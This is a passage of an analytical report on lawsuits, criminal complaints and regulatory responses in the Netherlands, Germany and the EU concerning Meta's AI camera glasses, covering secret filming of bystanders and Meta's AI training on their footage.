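The Amsterdam case is the most direct challenge to AI training on footage from the glasses, because three Dutch organisations have asked the court to forbid it. The court has until 24 December 2026 to rule. Two legal actions in Germany concern how companies sell the glasses, not AI training. The Dutch data protection authority has advised people not to buy the glasses, and five governments want a common EU position. The European Commission is confident that the existing rules are good enough, although it has proposed changing some of them.

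### What the Dutch organisations want

Offlimits runs a helpline for victims of online abuse, and The Firewall publishes journalism about large technology companies and campaigns against them. On 29 September, the two groups demanded that Meta and EssilorLuxottica withdraw the glasses from sale. The Firewall wrote that Meta also had to stop processing recordings of people who had not explicitly consented. *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026) reported that Meta did not answer by the groups' deadline.

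In court, the two foundations want a Dutch sales ban on glasses that can secretly record people. They also want Meta to change the glasses it has already sold so that they record only people who have explicitly agreed, or children whose parents have agreed. The Firewall's *Stop de Meta AI bril* adds a possible exception for people with a visual impairment who use such glasses on medical advice. Their glasses could describe the surroundings aloud but not record.

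The remaining demands would bar Meta from sending the footage to countries outside Europe that protect privacy poorly, which might rule out some foreign contractors. Meta also could not store, analyse or use footage of people living in the Netherlands without a valid legal basis under the GDPR. It could not train AI models on footage of people in the Netherlands.

The demand about a legal basis mostly repeats what the GDPR already requires, though a court order would add a financial penalty. The ban on training goes further, because the foundations' wording would apply it even if Meta could show a legitimate interest. It would also be awkward to carry out, because Meta cannot tell from a stranger's face where they live and would probably have to exclude every picture taken in the Netherlands. If a wearer had switched off location services, Meta might not know which pictures those were.

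The claimants want each defendant to pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys the court, up to €100 million, according to IT之家. The court may well set a much lower maximum. In an earlier Dutch case about Facebook and Instagram feeds, the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom asked for €250,000 a day, up to €100 million, as PYMNTS reported. The court first set the maximum at €5 million, and the appeal court later raised it to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

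### The legal grounds

The formal letter to Meta relied on Dutch criminal law, which restricts secretly photographing or filming people. The lawyers argued that the recording light is not always visible and that wearers can easily cover it. According to Darroch, they also argued that Meta commits an offence by storing the footage and training AI on it.

The argument about secret filming is the easier of the two to make. A wearer who films someone in a changing room may commit a crime, but Meta does not necessarily commit one by receiving the recording. A court would probably ask whether Meta knew, or should have suspected, that the recording was illegal. Meta could say that it receives too many pictures to know how people made each one.

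The claimants also rely on the GDPR, where Meta's knowledge of a particular recording matters less because Meta needs a legal basis for training on footage of any recognisable person, whether or not the wearer broke the law. The Digital Omnibus could affect this claim. If the judge bans the training because Meta has not shown a legitimate interest, Meta could return to court once the GDPR expressly mentions legitimate interest for AI. The reform would be less likely to undermine a ban based on Dutch criminal law, because it does not change national rules on secret filming.

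Two days after the hearing, The Firewall added a weaker argument, that the AI Act expressly prohibits AI systems that recognise emotions. Its reporters had found that the assistant could tell from a photograph that someone looked happy. But the provision they quote covers only workplaces and education, so it might apply to a teacher who used the glasses to check pupils' moods, but not to someone wearing them in a café.

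### How Meta and EssilorLuxottica defend themselves

Meta's main defence is that a manufacturer is not responsible for everyone who deliberately misuses its product. It says it designed the glasses for ordinary purposes, such as taking photos hands-free, and that the light shows when they are recording. A ban would harm the many customers who use the glasses properly, and people could still film secretly with another brand. Meta also told the court that the changes would amount to a compulsory recall and damage its ability to compete, according to IT之家. Dutch customers had bought only several thousand pairs by October, so Meta is probably more worried about other countries following the Dutch example than about losing Dutch sales.

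The two sides disagree about how common misuse is. Meta pointed out that Offlimits had received only a few reports about misuse of its glasses in the Netherlands, although they had been on sale for more than a year. Offlimits replied that many victims cannot report misuse because they do not know they were filmed. It also cited a De Telegraaf article about a Telegram group where people shared secret recordings of hundreds of Dutch women, according to Times of Suriname's *Rechter beslist over verbod op Meta-bril*, which reprints a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

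Offlimits is right that a low number of complaints is weak evidence that secret filming is rare. The Telegram group shows that such filming happens on a large scale, but the NOS report does not give the number of recordings made with Meta's glasses. Some people may have used phones or other hidden cameras.

None of this helps Meta much with AI training. Although wearers decide whether to film in a changing room, Meta decides whether to put a picture in a training dataset. The fact that other companies sell similar glasses is also irrelevant to that question. Meta's real answer is a denial, but press reports differ on whether it denies training on European footage at all or only denies doing so unlawfully.

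That denial could persuade the judge that a ban is unnecessary, because courts do not usually forbid something that a company is not doing and does not plan to do. But if Meta does not train on the footage, a ban would barely affect it and would give people more security than a statement by its lawyer. The judge could also ask Meta for a formal promise.

EssilorLuxottica says it neither processes nor can access the footage. If that is true, the demands about data and AI training should apply only to Meta. This defence does not help EssilorLuxottica against a sales ban, so its lawyers also argued that a ban would be excessive and achieve little while other brands remained on sale.

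Meta also argued that politicians or the regulator should decide whether to ban the glasses. In September the Dutch government rejected a general ban, and the regulator does not think simply banning the glasses is the solution, according to Times of Suriname. A judge might therefore hesitate to take the product off the market. But whether Meta has a legal basis for training AI on someone's image is an ordinary question of data protection law, and courts can decide it without ruling on the sale of the glasses.

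### What an Amsterdam ruling could settle

The claimants chose a *kort geding*, an urgent Dutch procedure that leads to a provisional decision. The judge estimates how a full trial would end and weighs both sides' interests, usually without hearing witnesses or appointing technical experts. This makes it hard to settle whether the glasses mask faces before sending pictures to Meta. The judge might decide instead that Meta should have provided better evidence, or that the claimants' own test was not enough.

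A judge can also temporarily stop the use of data without deciding whether it is lawful. The Amsterdam district court did this for a single Meta user on 19 June 2025, less than a month after a Cologne court had refused to stop Meta's training on public posts. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* explains that the Dutch court considered the matter urgent because the effects would be irreversible. It prohibited the use of the man's data until the main case was over.

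The same reasoning could help the claimants now, since Meta can hardly remove a picture's influence from a model after training. But the earlier order protected one known user who had clearly objected. An order covering everyone filmed in the Netherlands would affect Meta far more, and the judge would have to consider people who have never told Meta whether they object.

Any order is likely to face an appeal. In the Bits of Freedom case, a judge ordered Meta to change how Facebook and Instagram users choose their feeds. Meta appealed, and the appeal court temporarily suspended enforcement of the order before ruling on 10 March 2026 (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2026). A victory in December might therefore not immediately change the glasses or Meta's training practices.

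The case covers only the Dutch market. A German or Spanish court would not have to follow the ruling, though it might find the reasoning persuasive. Only the CJEU could settle the matter for the whole EU, and a national court would first have to refer a question to it. An urgent case is less likely to lead to a referral, because an answer often takes more than a year.

The practical effects could still reach other countries. If Meta had to make the light brighter or remove bystanders from Dutch pictures, it might change the software for the whole EU. A sales ban would be easier to confine to the Netherlands. If the claimants lost, the ruling would not establish that Meta may train on the footage, since the judge might have found too little evidence that Meta does so.

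### The German lawsuit and criminal complaint

On 24 November 2026, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband) sued Ray-Ban. According to Soares, it says buyers were not told that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. It also started proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising.

The lawsuit is about what companies tell their customers, not about AI training. If the federation wins, buyers may get a clearer warning about filming strangers. That could prevent some recordings, but the warning would not reach the people being filmed or limit what Meta does with their images.

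HateAid's criminal complaint of 12 August is more ambitious, as it seeks to stop the sale of one Ray-Ban Meta model in Germany. The complaint names the management of Meta, EssilorLuxottica companies including Ray-Ban, and four retailers: Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt. It relies on a German law against selling communication devices designed to film people without their noticing, according to Reuters' *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses*.

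A criminal complaint is a request to investigate, not a charge. Prosecutors in Frankfurt confirmed they had received the complaint about the glasses and said they would routinely check whether there were grounds for a deeper investigation. The law at issue does not regulate AI training, so whether Meta complies with it does not depend on whether Meta trains AI on the pictures.

Much depends on whether people can notice the recording. Germany's Federal Network Agency considers the glasses' recording light sufficient for now. It told Reuters that it was monitoring the market but not formally investigating any breaches.

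That reasoning works better for ordinary videos than for pictures taken for the AI assistant, because newer models don't turn on the light for those pictures. The camera still takes a picture of the people in view and sends it to Meta, though Meta could argue that the law concerns secret surveillance and that a wearer asking a question aloud is not spying. If the German authorities required a light for these pictures too, bystanders would have a chance of noticing the recordings that Meta is most likely to want for training.

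### What the Dutch and Irish regulators have done

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined six models of AI camera glasses and on 19 November advised consumers not to buy such glasses for general use for now. It considers them currently unsafe for both wearers and bystanders, and urged cafés, festivals and other venues to ban them in their house rules. The advice covers camera glasses in general and is not a ruling on whether Meta's AI training is lawful.

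House rules against the glasses may protect a café's guests better than a right to object, because Meta gets no pictures if nobody wears them. But staff would have to recognise the glasses, and most people in HateAid's survey could not confidently do so. The café would also have to decide whether to make an exception for a blind customer who uses the glasses to read the menu. The claimants in Amsterdam are willing to accept such an exception, but only if the glasses do not record. An assistant that sends pictures to Meta to describe them might not meet that condition.

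According to Gore-Langton, the AP warned in September that people may not share images from the glasses unless everyone shown has agreed. This seems too strict as a general rule, given the household exemption and the legal bases other than consent. The warning makes more sense as practical advice to people who want to post videos of strangers online.

The AP's powers over Meta are limited because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU has a *lead authority* in the country of its main establishment. For Meta, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which investigates, drafts a decision and consults the other authorities concerned. If any of them object and the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute. Another authority can act alone in an urgent case, but normally only on its own territory and for up to three months.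 The Hamburg commissioner had planned to use this power in 2025 against Meta's AI training on public posts.

The Irish regulator first raised concerns about Meta's glasses in September 2021, when the company was still called Facebook and had just launched its first pair with Ray-Ban. Together with the Italian authority, it questioned whether a small light was enough to tell people that someone was filming them. It asked Facebook to show that the light worked and to run a public information campaign.

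Neither those questions nor the Irish regulator's 2025 review of training on public posts settled whether Meta may train on pictures that wearers send to the assistant. In press accounts of the Amsterdam hearing, Meta cites no Irish decision that allows training on the glasses' footage. This is weak evidence that no such decision exists, since Meta would have had good reason to mention it.

The division of powers also helps explain why the Dutch organisations went to court. The GDPR lets people sue a company in the country where they live, without waiting for the lead authority to finish investigating. The Firewall says it had to sue because regulators were not enforcing existing laws. The criticism is somewhat unfair to the AP, which cannot take over the Irish authority's role, but it is a reasonable complaint about a system in which Dutch residents depend largely on a regulator in another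 country.

In September the Consumentenbond also called on the European Commission to restrict sales of the glasses in their current form, according to IO+'s *Consumer Association warns*. Its director, Sandra Molenaar, said that all photos and videos taken with the glasses go to Meta, which conflicts with Meta's account of private albums. She also complained, fairly, that Meta does not explain clearly enough what it does with the data it collects.

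### Five governments and the Commission's answer

The governments of Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want the EU to agree on a common approach to the glasses. According to Soares, their concerns include face recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. She does not mention AI training as a separate concern, though the protection of bystanders could include it.

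Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, responded at a meeting of EU ministers around the beginning of December. She acknowledged that the glasses need safeguards and said their benefits for medicine and people with disabilities do not exempt them from EU law. But she was confident in the existing rules.

Her confidence is easier to justify for face recognition than for bystanders. The GDPR already treats biometric identification strictly, and the AI Act bans some ways of building face databases. Bystanders also have rights under the GDPR, but they can seldom use them if they do not know Meta has their picture. Better enforcement could solve part of this problem without a new law. Regulators could, for example, require Meta to obscure faces in footage reliably or make the camera more noticeable.

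The Commission has expressed confidence in the existing rules while trying to change them. It could reconcile the two by saying that the Digital Omnibus is meant to simplify the GDPR and keep the same level of protection. On that view, the reform only confirms that companies may rely on legitimate interest for AI training, and bystanders would be as well protected as they are now.

The Commission's proposal makes that answer less convincing. It includes an unconditional right to object, which suggests that the Commission thought Article 21 gave people too little protection against AI training. If the Council's version becomes law without that right, Virkkunen could still say that bystanders have kept their existing rights, but they would not have the extra protection her own institution proposed.

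Germany pushed for the article on AI training, and none of the other four governments was reported as voting against the Council's position. That position contains no specific protection for people filmed by others. Spain's call for anonymisation came closest to such protection.

The governments could use the GDPR negotiations to close part of the gap they have described. They could require companies to remove bystanders from pictures before training AI on them, unless the training needs those people. Meta says its glasses already cover faces before sending pictures to its servers, so it would have difficulty arguing that such a rule is impossible to follow.
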